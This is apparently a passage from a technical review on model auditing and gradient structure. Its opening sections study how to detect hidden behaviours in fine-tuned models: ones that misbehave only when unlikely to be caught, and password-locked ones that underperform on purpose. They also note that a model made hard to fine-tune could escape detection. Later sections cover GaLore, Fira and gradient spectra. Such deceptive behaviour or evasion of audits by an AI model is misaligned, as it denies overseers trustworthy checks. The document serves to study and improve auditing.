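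The judge introduced a smaller bias. It declined to score 8.6% of answers in the hard-drugs condition, most of which recommended drugs, and Kane and colleagues left these out of the averages. This would tend to understate how much the control recommended drugs.

### Why only a middle range of fractions works

Training a very small fraction of the adapter's parameters teaches no model anything from the examples, so scores don't change, while training the whole adapter teaches nearly any model nearly any behaviour, and the ratio is 1 by definition. An auditor can see a difference only at fractions in between, where the suspected behaviour has started to appear but the control has not yet reached the same level. Across all their experiments, Kane and colleagues put this range at 3–25% of the adapter's parameters.

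An earlier study, *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024), found a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned 36 models to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always behaved well, and half misbehaved when they were unlikely to be caught. The researchers then trained the models to misbehave and guessed that the faster learner in each of 324 pairs was the one that already misbehaved in secret. They were right 90% of the time when they trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer, but only 63% of the time with full fine-tuning, where chance is 50%.

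Measurements of adapter capacity don't support the obvious explanation, that a small fraction of an adapter has room for a tendency the model already has but not for a new one. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, 5% of Gemma's adapter could hold more than 20 million bits, and the instruction to answer in Greek takes very few. Gemma must already have been able to write Greek, because 450 examples can't teach a language. In earlier experiments, training 10 to 100 parameters closed as much as half of the gap to full fine-tuning, yet here training over 10 million produced no Greek.

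A more likely explanation is that training a smaller fraction of the parameters slows learning. The Gemma and Qwen3.6 experiments used the same learning rate and number of training steps (100) for every fraction. If each parameter moves by about the same amount per step, training 5% of them initially lowers the loss about a twentieth as fast as training them all. The behaviours that appear within 100 steps are then the ones that required the smallest change to the model.

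Training the same 5% for many more steps, or at a higher learning rate, would test this, since it should eventually produce Greek answers if speed is the limit. The useful fraction would then depend partly on the training schedule, which could explain why it varies from case to case. The results of Clymer and colleagues suggest that an auditor could not get the same benefit by training the whole adapter and stopping earlier, since they compared models after only four steps and full fine-tuning still did poorly, though a different learning rate might have changed that.

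### What an auditor would need

Limited training can only confirm a suspicion, because the auditor must already have a behaviour in mind and write examples of it. The auditor also needs access to the model's weights and a suitable control. A positive result doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues tried few candidate behaviours and did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses real cases. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who checked 50 behaviours would expect two or three false alarms from a harmless model.

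They also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran such a comparison for 13 sets of tools. An AI agent questioned each model without knowing what to look for, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

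Newer methods also look for behaviours that the auditor hasn't named. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies singular value decomposition to the weight changes from fine-tuning. The method succeeded on 85–98% of AuditBench models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on conversations. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned, and reports the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. Limited training has an easier task than these methods because the auditor supplies the suspected behaviour. A fair comparison would give every method the same list of suspected behaviours and include models that have none of them.

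A model could also escape detection if someone had made it hard to fine-tune. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) raises this problem for tests that infer hidden knowledge from fast relearning, and adds that such tests have no clear threshold for what counts as fast. Controls help set the threshold, but a model that resists all fine-tuning would show no more sign of hidden knowledge than its control.

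### Tendencies and knowledge

A tendency is a pattern in what a model does when it could do otherwise, so a model can have an ability without a tendency to use it. For example, Gemma could write Greek but had no tendency to answer English prompts in it, and at 5% the method correctly gave that behaviour a score of zero. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability or knowledge the behaviour requires.

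Tendencies can also change a lot while abilities stay much the same. Soligo and colleagues found similar levels of distress in the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Later training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Further training on 280 pairs of examples, which taught Gemma to prefer calm responses, cut its share of highly distressed answers from 35% to 0.3% without lowering its scores in mathematics and reasoning. Applying limited training to this calmer Gemma would be a good test of whether the tendency had gone or was only harder to trigger.

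A small amount of training can also restore hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Training on one locked ability sometimes unlocked others, even ones with different passwords. If hidden behaviours are linked in the same way, a positive result from limited training might show that a model has a hidden behaviour without identifying which one.

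Applying the method to facts is harder because each training example would contain the answer. A model trained on a person's birthplace can repeat it whether or not it had already learned it. Distress can be tested on puzzles the model hasn't seen, but a fact can only be tested by rewording the same question. The 2024 unlearning study avoids this problem by retraining a model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and testing it on others that are independent of them. If the model recovers the second group, that information must still have been in the weights.

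How quickly a model learns a fact carries some information about whether it already knew it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that a model learns unknown facts substantially more slowly than known ones. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment on medical codes, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), latent facts had a 2.6-fold advantage. This is a much smaller contrast than 0.64 against 0.00, though the measures are not directly comparable. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also note that a term can be latent in one model and unknown to another, so researchers could compare two models on the same fact, as Kane and colleagues compared models on the same behaviour.

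The method seems most likely to carry over to facts that a model stores but fails to recall. In controlled experiments, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that identical training on new facts led to different recall, depending on which forms of request the model had practised beforehand. A model could learn to answer one form of request and apply that skill to many facts, so recall behaves partly like a tendency. Training a small fraction of parameters on one set of facts might therefore bring out others that the model had stored but could not state. It should not bring out facts the model had never stored, whatever fraction is trained.

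## Gradients that concentrate in a few directions, and training without those directions

In the fine-tuning experiments described so far, researchers chose in advance the few parameters or directions that training could change. Ordinary training has no such limit, but its gradients often concentrate in a few directions. In small networks, removing those directions hardly slows training, while keeping only those directions stops it. A low-dimensional gradient therefore may not mean that a network has little left to learn.

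### Curvature and the number of classes

The gradient gives the slope of the loss. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. Moving a distance s from the lowest point along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by λs²/2. A move of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the loss where the curvature is 1,000 and 0.00005 where it is 1.

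When a network sorts inputs into k classes, its loss tends to curve sharply along about k directions in parameter space and to be nearly flat along a vast number of others. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lies along the high-curvature directions. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Both datasets have ten classes. The ten directions of highest curvature at first held little of the gradient's squared length, but their share soon rose to nearly all of it. As a group, these ten directions changed little over hundreds of steps, while the next ten kept changing.

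They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small subspace. For a small enough step, the loss falls by the step size times the squared length of the gradient, so a step using only the part of the gradient in this subspace should reduce the loss almost as much as a full step.

A toy model in the same paper helps explain the link with the number of classes. It is a one-layer model trained on two classes, where all examples of a class are identical and the two classes have perpendicular inputs. With d input features, the model has 2d weights, but the loss depends on only two combinations of them, one for each class. The loss is flat along the other 2d − 2 directions, so the gradient has no component along them.

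Extending this calculation to ten classes gives 90 directions with some curvature. Once the model puts most of its probability on the right class and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones, ten of the 90 have about ten times the curvature of the others. Moving along one of those ten raises the score of the right label for examples of one class and lowers the scores of all the wrong labels, as a gradient step does. In this calculation, the number of steep directions comes from the number of labels and does not measure how well the network has learned them.

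Experiments with random labels similarly show that the training gradient can concentrate even when there is no general pattern to learn. Gur-Ari and colleagues used a quicker measure of alignment, on which a random vector within the steep subspace would score roughly 0.87. Networks trained on random labels scored 0.86 on both datasets, and the other networks scored between 0.89 and 0.99. On test examples, alignment stayed high only for networks trained on real labels, so alignment on new data may be more informative.

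### Training with and without the steep directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference directly. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer, the type of network used for language models, on 1,000 sentences labelled positive or negative. Once the part of the gradient in the steep directions averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in three ways. One run continued unchanged, one kept only the steep part of each update, and one removed that part. They recomputed the steep directions at every step.

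When training used only the steep part of the gradient, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Removing that part instead let the loss fall about as well as in ordinary training, even though the remainder is only about 31% as long as the whole gradient when the steep part is 95% as long. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

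The alignment came mainly from the randomness of the batches. When Song and colleagues computed the gradient from all the training examples at once, the share of the gradient in the steep directions quickly dropped to almost zero, and it returned when they went back to random batches. Smaller batches and added noise both increased it. Yet networks trained with and without random batches followed nearly the same path through parameter space. Networks with nearly the same weights must have nearly the same knowledge, so this share cannot measure knowledge, since it was close to one with random batches and close to zero without them.

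Large steps produced alignment with the steep directions even without random batches, because the network kept overshooting the lowest point in those directions and bouncing back. Keeping only the steep part of each update again stopped progress, even with Adam, whose updates align less with the steep directions. In the transformer, plain gradient descent had an effective step size of 0.01 in all directions, while Adam with momentum averaged 0.0004 in the steep directions and 2.66 in the flat ones. Among the training methods compared, those with larger effective steps in the flat directions trained faster.

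The experiments used small networks and small datasets, and they measured training loss, not performance on new examples. They still refute the claim that a direction must matter for learning if most of the gradient lies along it.

Song and colleagues use "bulk" for the subspace of flat directions, where the loss has little curvature. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses the same word for a subspace defined by how the trained weights respond to changes in the initial weights. Its finding that SGD makes no progress in the bulk seems to contradict Song and colleagues' result only because the two papers define the bulk differently.

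### A valley in numbers

Song and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a loss that has one steep direction, x, and one flat direction, y:

L(x, y) = (1000x² + y²)/2

This is a narrow valley whose floor runs along y and slopes gently down to zero. To imitate random batches, each training step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, so the average is L.

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), and 99.9% of its length lies along x. The loss is 0.175, with 0.05 from x and 0.125 from y, so even correcting x perfectly would leave most of the loss.

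With a step size of 0.0001, a step without noise would move x from 0.01 to 0.009. The random batch adds or subtracts another 0.005, so x ends up at either 0.014 or 0.004. Averaged over the two outcomes, the contribution of x rises from 0.05 to 0.053. Meanwhile y moves only from 0.5 to about 0.49995, but these small moves mostly point the same way and add up. After 10,000 steps, y is about 0.18. The expected losses at that point are:

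| Part of each update kept | Expected loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.026 |
| Steep direction only | 0.19 |
| Flat direction only | 0.067 |

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, give a general condition for this effect in quadratic losses with many directions. Suppose an update is restricted to a group of directions with curvatures λᵢ, distances cᵢ from the minimum and noise variances κᵢ². It lowers the expected loss only if the step size is below

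2 Σλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σλᵢκᵢ²).

At the starting point in the valley, this limit is about 0.000077 for x and 0.4 for y. The step size of 0.0001 lies between the two, so a step along x raises the expected loss and a step along y lowers it. Deng and colleagues prove that when the steep curvatures are much larger than the flat ones, such a range of step sizes exists for nearly every level of alignment. The exceptions matter more as the loss approaches its minimum.

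They also show that alignment tends to fall when the step size is below a critical value and to rise when it is above that value, unless alignment is already very high. If training starts far from the minimum and keeps the step size constant, alignment therefore falls at first and later settles at a high level. When the steps are small and the noise is equal in every direction, that level is the sum of the steep curvatures divided by the sum of all the curvatures. With 50 directions of curvature 100 and 450 of curvature 1, it is 5,000/5,450, or about 92%.

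That formula depends on what the network has learned only through the curvatures. A quadratic model leaves out the changes in curvature that occur as a real network trains, so the analysis explains how high alignment can arise but doesn't predict its value in a given network.

### How GaLore trains in a changing subspace

The steep directions above lie in the space of all parameters. Researchers studying language models usually examine the gradient of each weight matrix separately and count its large singular values. These are different kinds of concentration, because a change along a single direction in parameter space can have full rank in every matrix.

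*GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses low-rank gradients to save memory. Adam stores two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Pre-training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters takes at least 58 gigabytes, of which the weights account for only 14.

GaLore reduces the size of Adam's running averages. Every 200 steps, it computes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix's gradient and stores the r strongest directions as the columns of a matrix P. At each step, it multiplies the current gradient G by Pᵀ to get a smaller matrix, applies Adam to that matrix, and multiplies the result by P to get an update for the full weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an r of 1,024, P and the two running averages contain about 12.6 million numbers, compared with 33.6 million for ordinary Adam.

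Unlike LoRA, GaLore limits the rank of each update but not of the total change, since updates from different periods can add up to full rank.

Zhao and colleagues argue that gradients become low-rank during training. In a family of networks they call reversible, the gradient is an average of terms of the form A − BWC, where W is the weight matrix and the other matrices depend on the input. If A, B and C stay constant, each step multiplies the gradient's component along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. After 100 steps of size 0.1, a component with curvature 1 shrinks to 0.00003 of its original size, while one with curvature 0.1 shrinks only to 0.37 of its original size. The slowest-shrinking components eventually dominate, and if there are few of them, the gradient has low rank.

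This argument implies that the gradient ends up in the flattest directions, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues found it in the steepest. The results differ because the argument leaves out the randomness of batches, which keeps restoring the steep components. It fits the full-batch runs of Song and colleagues much better than it fits ordinary pre-training. Its general bound is also loose, since it limits the stable rank only to half the matrix's width, or 2,048 for a width of 4,096. Zhao and colleagues give a separate proof for one of the matrices in a transformer's MLP block.

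The GaLore experiments are more convincing than the theory. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 15.64 with GaLore, with r set to a quarter of the model's width, and 15.56 with ordinary training. After nearly 20 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 14.65 with GaLore and 14.61 with ordinary training. When the weights themselves were forced to be low-rank, the 1-billion-parameter model reached only 142.53. Low-rank updates were good enough at each step, but the weights that accumulated from them could not be low-rank.

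*GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 7-billion-parameter comparison with 500 billion tokens. GaLore lagged behind an 8-bit version of Adam for the first 150 billion tokens, led between about 200 and 380 billion, and finished with a similar validation loss. The two models also scored similarly on most other tests, but the validation loss is better evidence that GaLore kept up, because many of the test scores were close to guessing. For example, both models got 33% on a test with three possible answers and 51% on one with two.

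### What the discarded part of the gradient contains

GaLore discards the part of the gradient outside its r directions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fira* that this loses useful information, especially when r is small. Simply adding the discarded part, G − PPᵀG, back to each update hardly helped in a 60-million-parameter model. They attribute this to the lack of running averages for that part, which Adam needs to rescale it.

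Fira estimates the rescaling from the part of the gradient that GaLore tracks. If Adam shrinks the projected gradient from a length of 2 to a length of 0.5, Fira multiplies the discarded part by the same factor of 0.25 before adding it to the update. It can also compute a separate factor for each column. Fira also limits sudden growth in the gradient, which would otherwise cause spikes in the loss.

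Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compared GaLore and Fira with full-rank training and three other methods, including CoLA, which builds the model itself from low-rank layers. The perplexities were:

| Parameters | Full-rank training | GaLore | Fira | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.12 | 34.91 | 31.13 | 33.47 |
| 130 million | 25.09 | 25.62 | 23.18 | 25.79 |
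| 350 million | 19.43 | 19.87 | 17.40 | 19.58 |

Fira's lead over GaLore suggests that the part of the gradient GaLore discards was useful. But Fira also beat full-rank training, which discards nothing, so recovering that part can't be the whole explanation. Fira's coarser rescaling, its limit on gradient growth or a better choice of settings must also have helped. Shivagunde and colleagues could not separate these possibilities because they trained each model only once and took most settings from the original papers.

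They also found that models with similar perplexity can be different solutions. When they interpolated between the weights of models trained by two different methods, the loss rose far above that of either model, and these barriers grew during training. Two full-rank runs with different random seeds can also have a barrier between them, so comparing against such a pair would show how much of the difference comes from low-rank training. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, yet CoLA did best in several categories of downstream tests at the two larger sizes.

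*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examines GaLore's subspace most directly. Thomas split a single batch into two halves, computed the 128 strongest gradient directions from each, and measured the distance between the two subspaces on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (perpendicular). For Pythia-160M, an open language model, the distance was 0.725, and on average only about 39 of the 128 directions appeared in both halves. The subspaces before and after a full refresh interval of training were only slightly farther apart, at 0.742, so most of the apparent movement between refreshes is sampling noise.

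This is because the singular values decline smoothly. On average, the 128th is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, so a small change in the sample is enough to change which directions rank in the top 128. In the matrices Thomas examined, the effective rank of the gradient ranged from 89 to 358, and the top 128 directions accounted for only 46–68% of the sum of the singular values.

Averaging 64 gradients should shrink pure noise by a factor of 8, but it shrank the small singular values by a factor of only about 2.5 to 4. By this measure, the gradient has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that also contain information about how to lower the loss. This supports Fira's objection and suggests that "low-rank" is a misleading description of these gradients.

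GaLore can still work because it doesn't need the same subspace each time. In a 1-billion-parameter model, its 128 directions held about 67–73% of the gradient's squared length throughout training. Thomas argues that any set with the strongest directions and a sample of the weak ones would do about as well. But 128 directions chosen at random from 2,048 would hold only about 6% on average. This may be why Su and colleagues got much worse results with random projections, though other groups report that they work well. Thomas suggests that random projections are safest late in training, when fewer directions are reproducible.

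Thomas found the same pattern in ten language models, all trained with ordinary Adam, so GaLore did not cause it. In the Pythia family, the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 at 70 million parameters to about 21 at 6.9 billion. Larger models may have less left to learn, or the gradients in their wider matrices may be noisier, which would produce the same trend.

### Low-rank gradients from the structure of the data

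Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, show that the data alone can give a gradient a few dominant directions. They study a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Each example's contribution to the gradient of a hidden neuron's incoming weights is the example's input multiplied by the error on that example, the neuron's output weight and the slope of the neuron's activation function.

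If each neuron had the same slope for every example, each neuron's gradient would be a multiple of the same vector, the sum of the inputs weighted by their errors. The full gradient would then have rank one, however many examples there were. But the slopes vary between examples. This variation adds little structure when the inputs vary about equally in all directions, but when they vary much more along one direction, called a spike in the theory, the differences in slope reinforce one another and add a second rank-one term along the spike.

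The experiments used 750 examples with 1,000 input features and a hidden layer of 1,250 neurons. When the spike direction varied about 2.5 times as much as the others, the gradient had one unusually large singular value. When it varied about 12 times as much, the gradient had two. For still larger spikes, the theory predicts that the gradient can become approximately rank one again, now pointing along the spike. The term that depends on the errors was much weaker with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, than with smoother functions.

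The networks in these experiments were untrained. Their weights were random, in some cases with a slight tilt towards the spike, so their low-rank gradients cannot be a sign of knowledge.

The theory can't be applied directly to language models, which have many layers and one output for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier results, summarised in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026), also mostly concern small networks, and show that the gradient has a rank of about one under simpler assumptions about the data. But a few tokens in text are extremely common, and if their hidden states share a direction, a similar effect could appear in language models.

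### How much to credit to the model's knowledge

A gradient's low rank is by itself poor evidence of knowledge. It can come from the data, as in the untrained networks that Sonthalia and colleagues studied, or from the number of tokens, which limits the rank for any network. The gradient's alignment with the steepest directions is no better as evidence, because it appears even with random labels and can appear or disappear depending on the randomness of the batches.

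Knowledge can still affect the gradient through the model's errors. In the theory of Sonthalia and colleagues, one of the gradient's two main terms weights each input by its error, so the term shrinks and changes direction as the network learns. The effect on the gradient's rank is hard to predict. An untrained language model might have a low-rank gradient because it makes the same basic error on every text, giving common tokens too little probability. A model that has mastered everything except one kind of problem might also have one, because its remaining errors are alike. The rank could be higher between these two stages.

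Thomas's measurements of Pythia-160M at five points in its training fit this picture to some extent. The two halves of a batch agreed most early on, when the model had learned least, and less later. But this agreement measures reproducibility rather than rank, and smaller gradients late in training would also be more sensitive to noise, which could lower the agreement.

A useful control would be to compute gradients for the same texts, with the same loss and batch size, in a trained model and in a copy with random weights. Any difference between the two gradient spectra would then come from training. Comparing the five checkpoints comes close to this, but the first is from step 1,000, by which time the model has learned which tokens are common.

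## The gradient spectrum of good and bad training data

The gradient of a single example can indicate whether the example is worth training on. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li et al., 2025) reports that better examples give smaller gradients that spread over more directions. The paper interprets the wider spread as a sign of richer learning. But the better examples probably had longer responses, which would also widen the spread.

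### How the study sorted its data

The paper, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, covers nine pre-trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The instruction data, which pair requests with responses, came from three collections. WizardLM contains requests that a language model rewrote to make them harder, OpenHermes 2.5 combines about a million examples from many sources, and Magpie contains synthetic examples that its makers had already filtered for quality.

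Li and colleagues ranked the examples in each collection by four scores. IFD compares how well a model predicts the response with and without the request, and is high when the request helps little. InsTag counts the topics and intentions that GPT-4o finds in the request. GPT-4o also rated each request's difficulty from 1 to 10, and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the responses. For each score, they treated the top 200 examples as high quality and the bottom 200 as low quality. Only the reward score directly measures how good the response is, so "quality" here often means how demanding the request is.

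The comparison of reasoning data used s1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 wrote the solutions to both.

The loss for each example was the average over its response tokens. Li and colleagues computed the gradients of the query, key, value and output matrices in every attention block, but not those of the MLP blocks. They applied the singular value decomposition to each gradient and calculated its nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) and its effective rank.

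### Smaller gradients in more directions

The table gives the results for the output matrix of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the layers. The first number in each pair is for the better data.

| Data | Basis of comparison | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | IFD | 2.7 / 8.3 | 165.2 / 12.5 |
| WizardLM | InsTag | 3.3 / 5.9 | 180.5 / 22.3 |
| WizardLM | Difficulty | 3.3 / 5.2 | 167.8 / 20.7 |
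| WizardLM | Reward | 2.3 / 6.5 | 166.8 / 41.4 |
| Magpie | Difficulty | 3.3 / 3.3 | 195.1 / 151.7 |
| Reasoning | s1.1 / GSM8K | 2.5 / 2.8 | 509.9 / 263.1 |
| GSM8K | Worked solution / bare answer | 1.8 / about 65 | 111.7 / 22.6 |

All four scores gave the same pattern on WizardLM, so Li and colleagues say that the spectrum unifies them. For IFD, part of this agreement arises because Qwen2.5-7B computed both the score and the gradients. When GPT-2 computed the score instead, the gap in effective rank fell from 153 to 93.

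On Magpie, the nuclear norm did not separate easy from difficult requests, but the effective rank still did. When IFD was used to judge quality, the better Magpie examples had the larger nuclear norm, 3.5 compared with 2.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the nuclear norm stops being informative once all the data are reasonably clean, and they prefer effective rank as the finer measure.

Gradients from the solutions to even easy GSM8K problems had a higher effective rank than those from any of the instruction data. Li and colleagues also state that reasoning data give smaller nuclear norms than good instruction data, but the best-rewarded WizardLM responses, for example, had a nuclear norm of 2.3, lower than either reasoning set.

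They interpret a small nuclear norm as a sign that the data fit what the model has already learned, and a high effective rank as a sign that the update changes the model in many ways at once, which probably helps it generalise. They suggest this could explain why 1,000 examples from s1.1 are enough to improve a model's reasoning so much.

### What longer responses do to the two measures

A gradient's effective rank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the example. The better WizardLM examples must therefore have averaged at least 165 tokens, counting request and response, and the s1.1 examples at least 510. Examples in the low-quality groups could have been as short as a sentence or two. R1 tends to write much longer solutions to hard problems than to easy ones. But its solutions are often thousands of tokens long, so this limit alone doesn't explain an effective rank of 510.

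In a simplified calculation, lengthening a response raises the effective rank of its gradient but leaves the nuclear norm unchanged. If each response token by itself gives a rank-one gradient with a singular value of 6, a one-token response has a nuclear norm of 6 and an effective rank of 1. In a response of 100 such tokens, whose inputs are all perpendicular to one another and whose error signals are too, averaging the loss reduces each singular value to 0.06. The nuclear norm is still 6, but the effective rank is 100, although no token has become harder or more informative. If the text then becomes easier to predict and every error halves, the nuclear norm falls to 3 and the effective rank remains 100.

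The directions overlap in real text, so effective rank grows more slowly than length. The nuclear norm can't exceed the average for single tokens, and it can shrink as their contributions cancel. In this picture, the nuclear norm mainly reflects how large the model's errors are, and effective rank reflects how many different errors there are. A long response can raise effective rank. It can also lower the nuclear norm, because its later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict.

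Measurements by other groups agree with this. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) shows gradient rank rising with sequence length in BERT, an older language model. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) finds that fewer than 1,000 directions can reconstruct 70% of the gradient at a model's output scores, but a nearly exact reconstruction takes more directions as the batch grows, up to 30,000 for 500,000 tokens. Extra tokens thus add many weak directions, which raise effective rank more than stable rank. The 0.36 correlation Wang and colleagues found between input length and stable rank may therefore understate length's effect on effective rank.

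The Euclidean norm of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) falls as responses get longer. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the norm is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports a negative correlation between the norm and response length throughout the fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B.

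### Small gradients and prior knowledge

An earlier study from the same group, *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2024), partly controlled for length. It found that step-by-step solutions gave much smaller nuclear norms than bare answers. To check whether length was the reason, the researchers used Wikipedia text and made the responses up to ten times longer. The nuclear norm hardly changed, so they attributed the difference to the reasoning. The simplified calculation also predicts a nearly constant nuclear norm for text of constant difficulty, but it predicts a large rise in effective rank, which the 2024 study did not measure. The control therefore doesn't rule out length as an explanation for the later findings about effective rank.

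The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that a small gradient can indicate knowledge. Text about subjects with few Wikipedia page views produced much larger gradients than text about popular ones. Training data usually contains more text about popular subjects, so the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities and its errors are smaller.

Gradient size did not distinguish correct from irrelevant responses on the Wikipedia text, but it did on worked solutions. Shuffling whole sentences between the solutions to different problems raised the nuclear norm of the value-matrix gradients by an average of 81% on algebra problems and 47% on common-sense questions. The shuffling kept the total amount of text the same, so length probably doesn't explain the increase. For answers given without working, replacing the correct answer with a wrong one changed the nuclear norm by less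 than 1%.

A small gradient most directly shows that the model can predict the text, which may be because it knows the subject or because the text is formulaic or repetitive. A large gradient is just as ambiguous. The base Qwen2.5-7B solves most GSM8K problems when it can write out its steps, yet gradients on the bare answers had nuclear norms dozens of times larger than gradients on the worked solutions. The model could not predict the answers without working them out, even though it could do the arithmetic.

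### Patterns within and between model families

Li and colleagues also plotted both measures layer by layer. Within a model family, the curves had roughly the same shape at every model size and for both good and bad data. GSM8K solutions, for example, produced a peak in the middle layers of both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 models. The shape differed between families. In the 2024 study, the nuclear norm typically had two peaks in Gemma 2, one in Qwen2 and no clear peak in Llama 3. In every family, the better reasoning data still had a smaller nuclear norm and a higher effective rank.

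The gap in effective rank between s1.1 and GSM8K was larger in larger models, and Li and colleagues infer that these models are more sensitive to the quality of reasoning. Larger models also have wider matrices, which can have a higher effective rank. The figures below are for the output matrix.

| Model | Width | s1.1 | GSM8K | Gap | Gap as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 311.7 | 194.2 | 117.5 | 7.6% |
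| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 344.6 | 217.6 | 127.0 | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 509.9 | 263.1 | 246.8 | 6.9% |

The gap doesn't grow relative to width. The value matrices show the influence of architecture even more clearly. They have 256 outputs in both smaller models, where the effective rank for s1.1 was almost the same, 98.7 and 101.2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, where they have 512 outputs, it was 170.5.

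Li and colleagues suggest that the differences between model families come from architecture or pre-training. Measuring the same examples in copies of the models with random weights would help separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues also compared the gradients of neighbouring layers and found cosine similarities close to zero for all kinds of data, as expected for unrelated matrices with millions of entries.

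### Choosing training data by its gradients

Li and colleagues did not control for response length. They also did not fine-tune a model on data chosen by effective rank, so their results show that the measure agrees with existing quality scores, but not that choosing data with it improves the trained model.

Choosing data by effective rank might well help, simply because it would favour long responses. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 10,000 solutions chosen from 93,000. The model averaged 55.0 on eight tests after training on a random selection and 58.7 after training on the longest solutions, which gave it more than twice as much text to learn from (142 million tokens, compared with 60 million). To justify the extra computation, effective rank would have to do better than counting tokens.

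Gradients can provide information that length does not. Lee and colleagues reached 60.7 with 87 million tokens by choosing solutions whose gradients resembled those of a few examples of the target task. Their selection contained more text than the random one but about 40% less than the longest solutions, so length alone can't explain the result. Before comparing gradients, their method discards the strongest directions that the candidate solutions share. In their analysis, 50 such directions accounted for 87–89% of the variation, but removing them made the rankings easier to match to the right target task. The weaker directions therefore held much of the information about which skill a solution would train.

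A wide spread of gradients can also come from noise. Panigrahi and colleagues wanted to predict which teacher model's responses would best train a small student model. They tested a score based on the entropy of the gradient spectrum across many responses, with one gradient per response. The exponential of this entropy is an effective rank for the whole set. The untrained student's own nearly random responses had the highest entropy, 5.93, which corresponds to about 376 directions. After training on those responses, the student was right only 4% of the time.

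These responses also gave the largest gradients, so a rule based on Li and colleagues' results, requiring both a small gradient and a wide spread, would probably have rejected them. Panigrahi and colleagues combined size and spread in a single score and rescaled each gradient to account for response length. Across 15 teachers, the score's rank correlation with the trained students' accuracy reached 0.86.

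Such summaries may be better for comparing whole datasets than for choosing individual examples. *LESSER* (2026) compares statistics from the full gradient with those from the output layer alone. Both gave nearly the same ranking of teachers by effective rank, with a correlation of 0.93, but only about 14 of the 64 most central responses were the same.

### What a controlled test would hold fixed

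An experimenter could separate the effects of content and length by comparing familiar and unfamiliar material in both short and long responses, matching token count, writer and format at each length. If effective rank depends on the model's knowledge, it should differ between familiar and unfamiliar responses of equal length.

A simpler version would reuse Li and colleagues' examples, drop those shorter than about 200 tokens and cut the rest to that length. A further check would be to shuffle the words within each response, which keeps the length and vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. If the shuffled text had an equally high effective rank, high effective rank could not be a sign of rich content.

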